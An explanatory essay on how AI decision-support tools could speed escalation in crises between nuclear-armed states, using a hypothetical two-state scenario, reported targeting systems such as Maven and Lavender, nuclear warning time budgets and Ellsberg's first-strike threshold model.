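# How AI Decision Support Can Speed Escalation in Crises Between States

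## Crises, escalation and AI decision aids

AI decision support in a crisis means software that gives political and military leaders warnings, assessments, forecasts or options but leaves the decisions to them. Armed forces already use such software in war, mostly to find and assign targets. Its effect on decisions made before a war, or to contain a small clash, is much less clear. Many researchers fear that it makes escalation faster and more likely, while supporters expect it to prevent mistakes by giving leaders better information.

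### Crisis, escalation and stability

A crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see an increased chance of war and limited time to act. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) use a similar definition in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of past crises. They count a foreign policy crisis only when a state's top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Because all three conditions are perceptions, software that changes what leaders perceive can deepen a crisis even when the actual situation stays the same.

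Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, stresses that escalation thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, and one side may not notice a threshold that matters greatly to the other. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

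The RAND study distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping for a decisive advantage. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

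Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In 1950, United Nations forces drove north into North Korea. Officials had considered the possibility that China would enter the war, but dismissed it. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but the warning was too subtle, and Beijing did not realise that it had failed. China intervened, and the fighting lasted two more years. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because leaders do not know that they are choosing to escalate. They need to know how the other side will see the act, and AI decision aids are supposed to provide that kind of knowledge.

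Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to strike first. James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), ties it to the fear that the other side is about to use nuclear weapons, which may lead a state to use its own first. Cold War analysts modelled this danger mainly with technical factors such as missile accuracy and silo hardness, partly because these were easy to quantify. Acton adds factors that are harder to quantify, including emotion, pressure, bad advice, misperception and poor communication. If AI aids change crisis stability, much of the change will come from their effect on these human factors.

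### What an AI decision aid does

An AI decision aid, or decision-support system, gives people warnings, assessments, forecasts or options, but people make the decisions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes software used for physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds, because no human is using it to decide.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which gathers many kinds of military data and helps staffs choose targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using the system in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, and that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn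 hours or days of work into seconds. AI could speed up the work this much while humans still make the final decisions, and the worry about crises begins with that speed.

Very different kinds of software count as decision aids. A classifier that flags missile launches takes in a narrow stream of data, such as the heat a satellite detects, and labels each event as a launch or something harmless. It also gives each event a score, and operators choose the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold misses fewer real launches but causes more false alarms, and engineers can measure both errors using recordings of test launches and ordinary days. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. If asked how to respond to the launch, it produces several paragraphs of fluent reasoning by repeatedly predicting what text should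 come next. Engineers have no answer key for checking this advice, because nobody can look up whether "wait an hour" is the correct response to a crisis that has not happened yet.

The difference affects how thoroughly anyone can test an aid before relying on it. Probasco and colleagues argue that a tightly scoped tool is easier to validate, and they worry about LLM products that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" for tasks as different as identifying enemy units and drafting plans. The tools also deal with different subject matter. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) contrasts predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which follows physical laws, with inferring an adversary's intentions from its actions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that data about war is scarce and that LLMs can present wrong information confidently.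 A government may chain the tools together, so that an AI adviser (an aid, usually built on an LLM, that recommends a course of action) treats the classifier's alarm as fact and bases its advice on it. That advice may leave out the uncertainty in the classifier's original score.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that AI decision aids can push leaders into a war they did not want, even though a human makes every decision, by changing what the leaders see, how long they have to decide, or what the adversary sees. Writers on AI risk also describe catastrophes in which an AI system pursues its own goals, but this claim does not depend on that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes military escalation that emerges from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, with no AI deciding to start a conflict.

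Keeping a human in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the system has already framed the decision by the time a commander formally authorises force. SIPRI takes a similar view of nuclear risk, seeing more danger in people losing the conditions they need to exercise judgement than in people being removed.

A serious objection comes from AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which argues that political leaders are far too confident in themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement on the most important decision of their lives. That is probably true of many leaders, and it would make scenarios in which a president obeys an AI adviser less plausible. The objection applies less to scenarios in which the president never consults the adviser but reads a briefing that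 AI tools helped to write. AI Frontiers also argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

### State A and State B

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states, State A and State B, dispute a strait that lies between them. One night a frigate from State A and a patrol ship from State B collide, and nineteen of State B's sailors drown. Each government blames the other's captain. State B's generals have no plan to fire their missiles, but they fear that State A may exploit the confusion, so they send their mobile launchers from their bases into the countryside, where they are harder to hit.

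Real governments have taken similar precautions. Acton recounts that in August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came dangerously close to the East Coast. Dispersal makes forces safer, but it can also send an escalatory signal that leaders did not intend.

State A has an AI decision aid that combines satellite images, radio intercepts and ship tracks. Forty minutes after the first launcher moves, the aid correctly reports that State B is dispersing its missiles. It also estimates a 70 per cent probability that State B is preparing to launch, and predicts that State A will lose track of the launchers within three hours. An AI adviser lists possible responses and ranks dispersing State A's own missiles first.

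The duty officer passes all this up, as the rules require. Analysts want to verify the 70 per cent figure, but a proper check takes half a day. The president rejects a strike and chooses what looks like the careful option, dispersing State A's own missiles and waiting. Meanwhile, State A's coastal radars switch from searching to tracking State B's aircraft, because engineers linked the radars to the aid's threat score months ago. Nobody in the capital thinks of the radar change as a message to State B.

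State B's leaders expected State A to take a day to notice their precaution, but within two hours they see missiles moving and radars tracking their aircraft. To them, such a fast response looks planned in advance. They order a conventional strike on two radar stations to blunt the attack they now expect. State B's planners do not know that those stations also feed State A's nuclear warning network. With part of that network gone and the aid's estimate up to 90 per cent, State A's president authorises an attack on every launcher it can still find. By morning the two states are at war, although everyone involved followed the rules and made a defensible choice on the information they had.

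The aid contributed to escalation in three ways. First, it left State A's leaders less time to decide. Its early warning should have given them longer to think, but the three-hour deadline that came with it ruled out the half-day check. Second, it made misperception worse. The aid detected the dispersal correctly but misjudged its purpose, and expressing that misjudgement as a percentage made it seem more precise than a colonel's hunch would have. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, makes such a number harder to dismiss. Third, it automated signals. The radars sent State B a signal that no one in State A had decided to send, and State B's leaders could not have known that it came from software.

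### Comparing the crisis with and without the aid

The example is invented, and small changes could make it end well. Suppose the aid had also reported that State B's warheads were still in storage, and that State B had dispersed its missiles in each of its last four crises without firing. The second fact gives a base rate, which is how likely an event is before the new evidence is taken into account. State A's president might then have telephoned State B and taken no further action that night.

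So a bad outcome with an aid in the room proves little. An aid accelerates escalation only if the same crisis would have gone better without it. For a given crisis, the quantity of interest is

effect of the aid = P(war, with the aid) − P(war, without the aid)

where P stands for probability. Imagine a hundred crises like the collision. If five end in war with the aid and eight would have done so without it, the aid has prevented three wars, even though every one of the five would produce headlines about AI. If the second figure is two, the aid has caused three. Knowing only that five crises ended in war does not distinguish these cases.

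The baseline for comparison is a crisis managed without AI, by tired staffs with older software and incomplete files. *Dangerous Thresholds* reports that in 1914 the German chancellor ordered mobilisation while still hoping to keep Britain out of the war. Only the German army could have told him that its plan sent troops into Belgium, which Britain had a treaty commitment to defend. A decision aid that showed him this might have been very valuable.

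Each route needs its own comparison of a crisis with the aid and without it. For time, the comparison is of how long leaders have left to deliberate. For misperception, it is of how far their beliefs are from the truth, and for signals, of what the adversary concludes. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop where technology and regional experts responded to an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and how its advice compared with that of the people at the table, so the assistant could have slowed them down. One workshop cannot settle whether AI speeds up decisions, but it shows that the claim needs checking.

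The comparison also doesn't account for crises that happen because leaders have the aid. If a good aid makes leaders more confident, they may send ships into the strait that they would otherwise have kept at home. The aid could then improve how leaders handle each crisis and still increase the number of crises.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No one can rerun a real crisis, and nuclear powers seldom fight each other. No full-scale war has been observed between nuclear powers whose leaders relied on AI decision aids. The nearest case is the May 2025 clash between India and Pakistan, which The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes as brief but intense, with drone strikes and counter-strikes on military installations. Adarsh (2026), in *How Operation Sindoor Defined a New Era of Technology in Defence*, reports that AI played a role in the Indian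 operation. Determining whether it affected escalation would require knowing what the leaders on each side saw and what they would have done otherwise.

Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back. American policymakers did so in 1962, when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a good reason to doubt any account in which one faulty alert leads straight to war. It is a weaker objection to the example of State A and State B, because the wars Lin-Greenberg calls rare began without policymakers' authorisation, and both governments in the example authorised every attack.

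Researchers use theory, past crises, experiments and wargames in place of direct observation. Theory can show that a path to war exists, but it reveals little about how often anyone would take it. Past crises involved real leaders and real stakes. The ICB Project's *Project Info* page describes an effort to cover every military-security crisis since the First World War, with data now reaching 2021. Almost all of that record predates modern AI aids, so it is useful for studying crises without them but offers only slight evidence about crises with them.

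In experiments, researchers can give the same scenario to two randomly chosen groups, one with an AI aid and one without, and compare their choices, though no real country is at risk. A wargame is a structured simulation in which players make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences, so it adds the interaction that a questionnaire leaves out. Some researchers now use AI models as the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) did this with simulated nuclear crises, on the grounds that earlier work had to theorise about how AI systems reason without data on their actual decisions. Such games can be run many times, but they measure what the models choose, which may differ from what a president would do after reading their advice. Games with human experts come closer to measuring that, but they are repeated so few times that the effect of the aid is hard to separate from chance differences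 between players.

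## Finding where AI enters the decision

A leader deciding whether to fight usually sees a short briefing, a map and a few options, which many people and machines have already worked on. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that even the use of a nuclear weapon comes at the end of a process that runs through many connected systems. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

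Tracing each statement in the briefing back to its source shows where AI entered the decision. The decision path has six stages: sensing, combining intelligence, forecasting, drafting options, communicating and executing.

### Six stages from sensor to leader

At the sensing stage, satellites, radars and radio receivers collect data, and a classifier picks out what may matter. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Operators at a warning centre may catch a false alarm, because it appears on their screens. They are much less likely to notice a real missile that the software has filtered out, and if they miss it, no warning would reach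 the leader.

Software then combines the data with other intelligence. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a tool that would merge live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Analysts would see the alerts, but the unit also wants the tool to connect directly to automated command systems, so some output may go to other machines.

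The error to look for here is double counting. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 100, and a certain report is ten times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if not. Counting the report once raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the same report also arrives through a second agency and the software treats it as independent, the odds become even. The leader sees a probability of 50 per cent and cannot tell that the software counted the same report twice.

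Forecasting software estimates what will happen next. Intelligence staff see these estimates first and decide which to pass on. A well-tested prediction of where a missile will land and a guess about the adversary's intentions can both reach the leader as percentages on the same page.

At the next stage, an aid drafts options. Tucker (2026) describes one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Planners may see a long list, while the leader sees only the three or four options that remain. People tend to argue over a bad option on the list, but they usually don't raise a good one that was left off, such as a telephone call to the other capital.

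Communicating means turning all this into briefings, translations and messages. An LLM may shorten a ten-page assessment to a paragraph and drop the word "possibly". The analyst who wrote the assessment would notice the change, but may never see the summary.

The last stage, executing, covers actions taken after a decision and sometimes without one. Software can route orders, assign aircraft or change a radar's mode when a threat score passes a set level. Local crews see this happen, but the leader may learn of it only from the adversary's reaction.

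### An error that travelled up the chain

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report circulated across the US military and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Commanders called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating (2026) adds in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air.

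This is the closest public case to the danger discussed here. The error entered while an analyst was interpreting intelligence, and by the time the report reached operational commanders it looked like any other. Officials caught the mistake, but late. The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and nobody has publicly explained how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake.

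It is also hard to say how much AI is to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. An analyst without a chatbot might have misread the same cargo, but would probably have had to cite a document or photograph that a colleague could check.

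### Targeting systems in use

Most of what is publicly known about military decision aids concerns targeting. The US company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in units such as the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Each person therefore answers for about a hundred times as much output as before, so the saving in labour is poor evidence that anyone has more time to check that output.

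Maven's largest test so far came in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used it to cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A retired admiral quoted in The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* gave a higher rate, saying the military processed roughly a thousand potential targets a day and hit most of them. He may have been describing a busy early phase. Maven now also incorporates Anthropic's LLM, Claude, so it does more than recognise objects in images.

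Harper reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. With a single shared picture, commanders don't have to reconcile several, but they also can't see separate systems disagree, which is sometimes the only warning that one of them is wrong.

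On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, though Maven's exact role remains unclear. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Palantir has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. A human check does little good if the military no longer trains enough people to carry it out. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. By 2017 Shanahan could hardly find people to do the work.

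Israel's best-known systems are Gospel and Lavender, which its forces used in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target before approving it. It called the officers a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They read the pattern of strikes as reflecting the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement. Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that writers often repeat the rubber-stamp claim without empirical evidence. No public record of approval times settles the dispute. But even if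 Kahn and colleagues are right, much of the human judgement took place earlier, when a commander decided how sure the system had to be. Anyone tracing a crisis decision should therefore find out who set such thresholds and whether the leader knows them.

Kahn and colleagues write that Ukraine's forces use systems such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool and search data from battlefield sensors and to receive recommendations. Soldiers and field commanders are the main users, so an error in these systems would usually reach a political leader only indirectly, in a report on how the fighting is going.

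### Why targeting is a weak guide to a crisis

Nearly all of this evidence comes from wars that had already begun. A targeting officer asks whether a certain building is a command post after someone else has decided to use force. A president in a crisis has to decide whether to use force at all, which depends on what the adversary intends and how it would respond. Satellite images show neither, so an AI aid that is excellent at identifying command posts could still be useless for the president's decision.

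Targeting also gives staff many chances to learn, because a campaign of 13,000 strikes leaves thousands of results to compare with what they expected. But a government may go decades between serious nuclear crises, and even afterwards it may never learn what the other side was planning.

Delay is also more useful in a crisis than in a war. Commanders at war have good reason to want answers in minutes, because a mobile launcher that escapes may fire the next day. In a crisis, waiting a few hours may give the adversary time to explain itself or pull back. The reports from Iran show that AI can get information to commanders sooner, but not that a leader would use the saved hours to act rather than to think.

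Some lessons do carry over to a crisis. The same staffs, databases and software will be in use when the next one starts, and they will have the same errors. Shereshevsky also argues that armed forces have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they could not find them all. As an illustration, he contrasts a human team that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. He stresses that this is a theoretical argument about restraint in war. The equivalent in a crisis would be a leader who once had no detailed strike plan ready and now has several. This plausibly makes a strike more tempting, but nobody has shown that it does.

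### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications that a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Asking whether AI is "in" nuclear command and control is too vague, because software that schedules maintenance and software that assesses an incoming attack would both count.

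Agahi writes that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, but that people interpret the results. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while humans kept authority. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that nuclear work was continuing, for example on cybersecurity for nuclear communications.

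Two more recent items suggest that AI is moving into nuclear systems. The Defense Innovation Unit's September request covered space and missile threats in general, but Agahi discusses it as a possible part of improved nuclear early warning. That month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

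That is mostly compatible with Shanahan, who wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures. He was describing the core systems, and he considered AI in the systems around them "all but certain". Although cybersecurity software does not advise a president, that example does suggest that AI has since come closer to the core.

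Much less is public about Russia. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, but Perimeter is an older kind of automation and not evidence of modern AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) judged that Russia, China and the United States would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI, but this forecast does not establish what Russia has deployed since.

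China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the pledge does not cover warning or intelligence. The public evidence of China's military use of AI concerns conventional forces. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis of how China is building AI into warship management. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Jing'an, claims to have located more than 100 US warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications but still find their growth worrying. The lack of public evidence that Russia or China uses AI in nuclear decisions is only weak evidence that they don't, since either government would have reason to hide it.

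AI in conventional systems can affect a nuclear crisis even if no nuclear system uses AI. The leader's picture of the crisis comes largely from ordinary intelligence, such as the report on the Chinese ship. Shanahan adds that staff may use an LLM for a non-nuclear assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning without any label, and he wants officials to disclose such use. Conventional surveillance can also find nuclear forces. If AI helps a state track mobile launchers or submarines reliably, its adversary may fear losing the ability to retaliate and so have a reason to strike early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also describes a benefit, since faster processing of sensor data could give leaders more time.

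### Tracing State A's decision

In the example of the two states and the strait, State A's president made two important decisions, first to disperse State A's missiles and later to attack State B's launchers. The table lists, in order, the AI output that led to them.

| Stage | AI output | Who saw it | What the president could not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing and combining | A correct report that State B was dispersing its missiles | Duty officer, analysts, president | How far the images and intercepts were independent |
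| Forecasting | A 70 per cent probability of launch preparations, and three hours until State A lost track | Duty officer, analysts, president | That one figure was a guess about intentions and the other a calculation about sensors |
| Drafting options | A ranked list with dispersal first | President and staff | Any option the adviser had left out |
| Communicating | Nothing new: the duty officer passed the output up | President | What the half-day check would have found |
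| Executing | A threat score that switched coastal radars to tracking | Radar crews | The switch itself |
| Forecasting again | A 90 per cent estimate after State B's strike | President | Whether the loss of two radar stations had raised the figure |

The president could have questioned every output here except the one that moved the radars. Someone could have found that one only by listing, before the crisis, every piece of equipment that uses the threat score.

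## Counting the time leaders have to decide

With enough time, State A's president could have questioned most of what the AI produced that night. Anyone judging an AI system can work out beforehand how much time a leader would have by taking the time until the deadline and subtracting the time needed for every step that must happen before the leader can choose.

### Drawing up a time budget

In a nuclear attack, the missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). The American warning system needs up to three minutes to detect the launch, and its crews have three or four more minutes to decide whether the warning is genuine. Senior officers then confer and brief the president for no more than a minute.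 The president has at most 12 minutes to decide, and probably much less.

The order also has to reach the launch crews in time. Blair (2018) estimates in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that up to 400 American missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Assuming it takes another five minutes to get the president and advisers onto a secure call, the steps add up to 18 minutes and leave 12 to decide.

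Suppose an AI aid cuts the assessment from four minutes to one. Agahi describes how software might help by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The table shows the same steps for a launch from a submarine near the American coast, whose missiles Blair says could arrive in 15 minutes.

| Minutes | Land-based, no AI | Land-based, with AI | Submarine, no AI | Submarine, with AI |
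| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assessment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Convening the call | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left to decide | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |

The aid gives the president three more minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based missile, an increase of a quarter. For a missile from the nearby submarine, the aid only makes up the shortfall and leaves no time to decide, so the president would still have to skip a step or give up on launching before impact. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) put the flight time of Russian submarine missiles at about 25 minutes, because Russia did not then keep submarines near the American coast. That flight time would leave seven minutes to decide without the aid and ten with it.

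Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair writes that in some high-threat situations the president may have six minutes or less, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The procedures are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is right. If Lewis is right, saving three minutes would at least double the president's time.

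Russian leaders have less time to begin with. American submarines can fire from positions 15 minutes or less from Russian territory, and Podvig calculates that satellites and radars together may not confirm an attack until ten minutes before impact. Postol (2024) gives Russian leaders seven or eight minutes of radar warning against submarine missiles. Faster software helps little, because radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Podvig writes that Soviet planners are believed to have coped by assuming that an attack would come only during a crisis, when they would have time to disperse mobile launchers and move leaders into bunkers. The plan is sensible for a state with so little time, but dispersing launchers can alarm an adversary, as State B's dispersal did.

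Most crisis deadlines are less rigid than the one set by a missile's flight time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress required, distinguishes decisions that must be made in minutes from those that allow hours or days. It also points out that a president can always choose not to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. An American president who let the deadline pass would mainly lose the option of launching the silo-based missiles before they are hit, since submarines at sea could still retaliate later. *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that striking back later gives leaders more time to understand events, though any nuclear explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe.

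State A's three-hour deadline was the softer kind, because losing track of the launchers would not destroy anything. An AI aid that finished the analysts' half-day check in one hour would have left the president two hours to think about the result.

### The fear of being struck first

A deadline is most dangerous when leaders believe that whoever strikes first will suffer less. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how this belief can make each side's fear of attack increase the other's. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how afraid a state would have to be before striking first looked better than waiting.

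Let peace cost nothing. Striking first costs a, because the adversary will retaliate with whatever survives, and being struck first costs b, which is usually larger. The leader thinks the adversary will strike with probability q. Then

expected loss from waiting = q × b

loss from striking first = a

A leader who wants to minimize expected loss strikes when q × b is greater than a, that is, when q is greater than a/b. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk".

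Suppose a state would lose 60 if it struck first (a) and 100 if it waited and was attacked (b). Striking has the lower expected loss only when the chance of attack is above a/b, which is 0.6. A leader who puts the chance at 40 per cent expects to lose 40 by waiting and 60 by striking, and so waits. Now suppose AI helps the state find and destroy more of the adversary's missiles, so that fewer are left to retaliate and a falls to 30. The threshold falls to 0.3, and the same leader with the same estimate now does better by striking, although the adversary has done nothing new.

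The adversary's threshold changes too. If State A can destroy more of State B's forces in a first strike, being struck first becomes worse for State B. For example, if State B's b rises from 100 to 150 while its a stays at 60, its threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4, even though it has bought no new weapons.

Ellsberg gave a similar real-world example, the stationing of American medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles were fixed, slow to launch and easy to destroy, so they would barely weaken a Soviet surprise attack. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first. Ellsberg concluded that they would lower both sides' thresholds and might make the Soviet Union think an American attack was more likely.

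The feedback starts with each side estimating a 25 per cent chance that the other will strike, which is below State A's new threshold of 30 per cent and State B's of 40 per cent. State B's leaders then learn about the new targeting system and realise that State A is close to its threshold. They raise their own estimate to 45 per cent, which takes State B over its threshold. State A's analysts can work this out, so they have good reason to expect an attack, and State A crosses its threshold too. Under the old thresholds of 60 per cent, State B's jump to 45 per cent would have led neither side to strike.

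Better targeting alone would not start the spiral, because a strike would not be worthwhile if both sides were certain that the other would wait. Ellsberg listed reasons why some suspicion always remains, including mistaken estimates, changing circumstances and impulsive or unauthorised acts. He warned that when the threshold for striking is low, even the ambiguous alarms that every warning system occasionally produces could make a strike look rational.

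The model is a simplification, and Ellsberg said of the framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". It gives the leader only two choices, which rules out a telephone call, a partial measure or waiting an hour for better information. It also assumes that leaders know q, a and b, and that they minimise expected loss. State A's president heard an estimate of 70 per cent and still refused to strike, which is a mistake under the formula if the threshold is 0.6 or 0.3. But a president who thinks starting a nuclear war would be nearly as bad as suffering an attack might put a at 95, and then waiting is correct at any estimate up to 95 per cent. Nobody can measure the ratio between those two losses.

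A time budget matters because a leader who can wait at little risk has no reason to strike on a 40 per cent estimate when the next report may cut it to 5 per cent. If the deadline arrives before that report, the leader has to act on the 40 per cent estimate. An AI system's effect on targeting may matter more for crisis stability than the minutes it saves in assessment.

### Who gets the saved minutes

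Faster assessment should leave leaders more time to think, as some people who have worked on nuclear policy argue. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, suggests that AI could detect an attack sooner and give a president more time and information to decide whether to respond at once or ride it out. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the head of US Strategic Command expects AI to spot signs of change long before human analysts do, giving leaders earlier warning.

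This is a good argument, and it is hard to dispute for a missile already in flight. Assessing the missile faster does not make it arrive earlier, so if the procedures stay the same, the president gets the saved minutes to decide.

Blair writes that President Obama told the Pentagon to find ways to increase warning and decision time, yet nuclear exercises kept pushing the president towards a quick launch, sometimes after a briefing of only 30 seconds. If a direct presidential instruction did not change that practice, better software probably won't either. Brown and Lewis argue in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that a president who wants more time has to order the armed forces to plan for retaliation over days.

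Warning leaders earlier can also give them more time to decide but less certainty that an attack is real. Blair writes that Strategic Command now tries to gain time by alerting the president before it has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has lifted off. As a result, presidents have several times received warnings of threats that were still ambiguous. An AI aid that flags possible launches sooner could lead to more of these warnings. The president would have more minutes, but would spend them worrying about events that a slower system might have ruled out before anyone raised an alert.

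More information can also use up the time leaders have to decide. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI may overwhelm leaders during a crisis. Leaders may be better off with one clear report and twelve minutes to decide than with forty reports and fifteen minutes.

Commanders may also come to expect faster answers. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that once an organisation measures success by speed and the number of targets, people have less opportunity to deliberate and their judgement can become a formality. The evidence comes from targeting, where staffs in the Iran war appear to have used much of their extra speed to strike more targets. The pressure could be weaker in a political crisis, since presidents aren't rewarded for making more decisions. But their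 staff may still find it awkward to ask for six hours when the software has already given an answer.

The adversary can also cancel out the time saved by moving faster itself. Suppose State A normally needs six hours to assess a move by State B, and State B waits twelve hours before moving again. State A's leaders have six hours to decide. An AI aid cuts the assessment to one hour, which gives them eleven. But State B sees how quickly State A now reacts, buys a similar aid and starts making its next move after three hours. State A's leaders then have two hours to decide, four fewer than before either side had AI.

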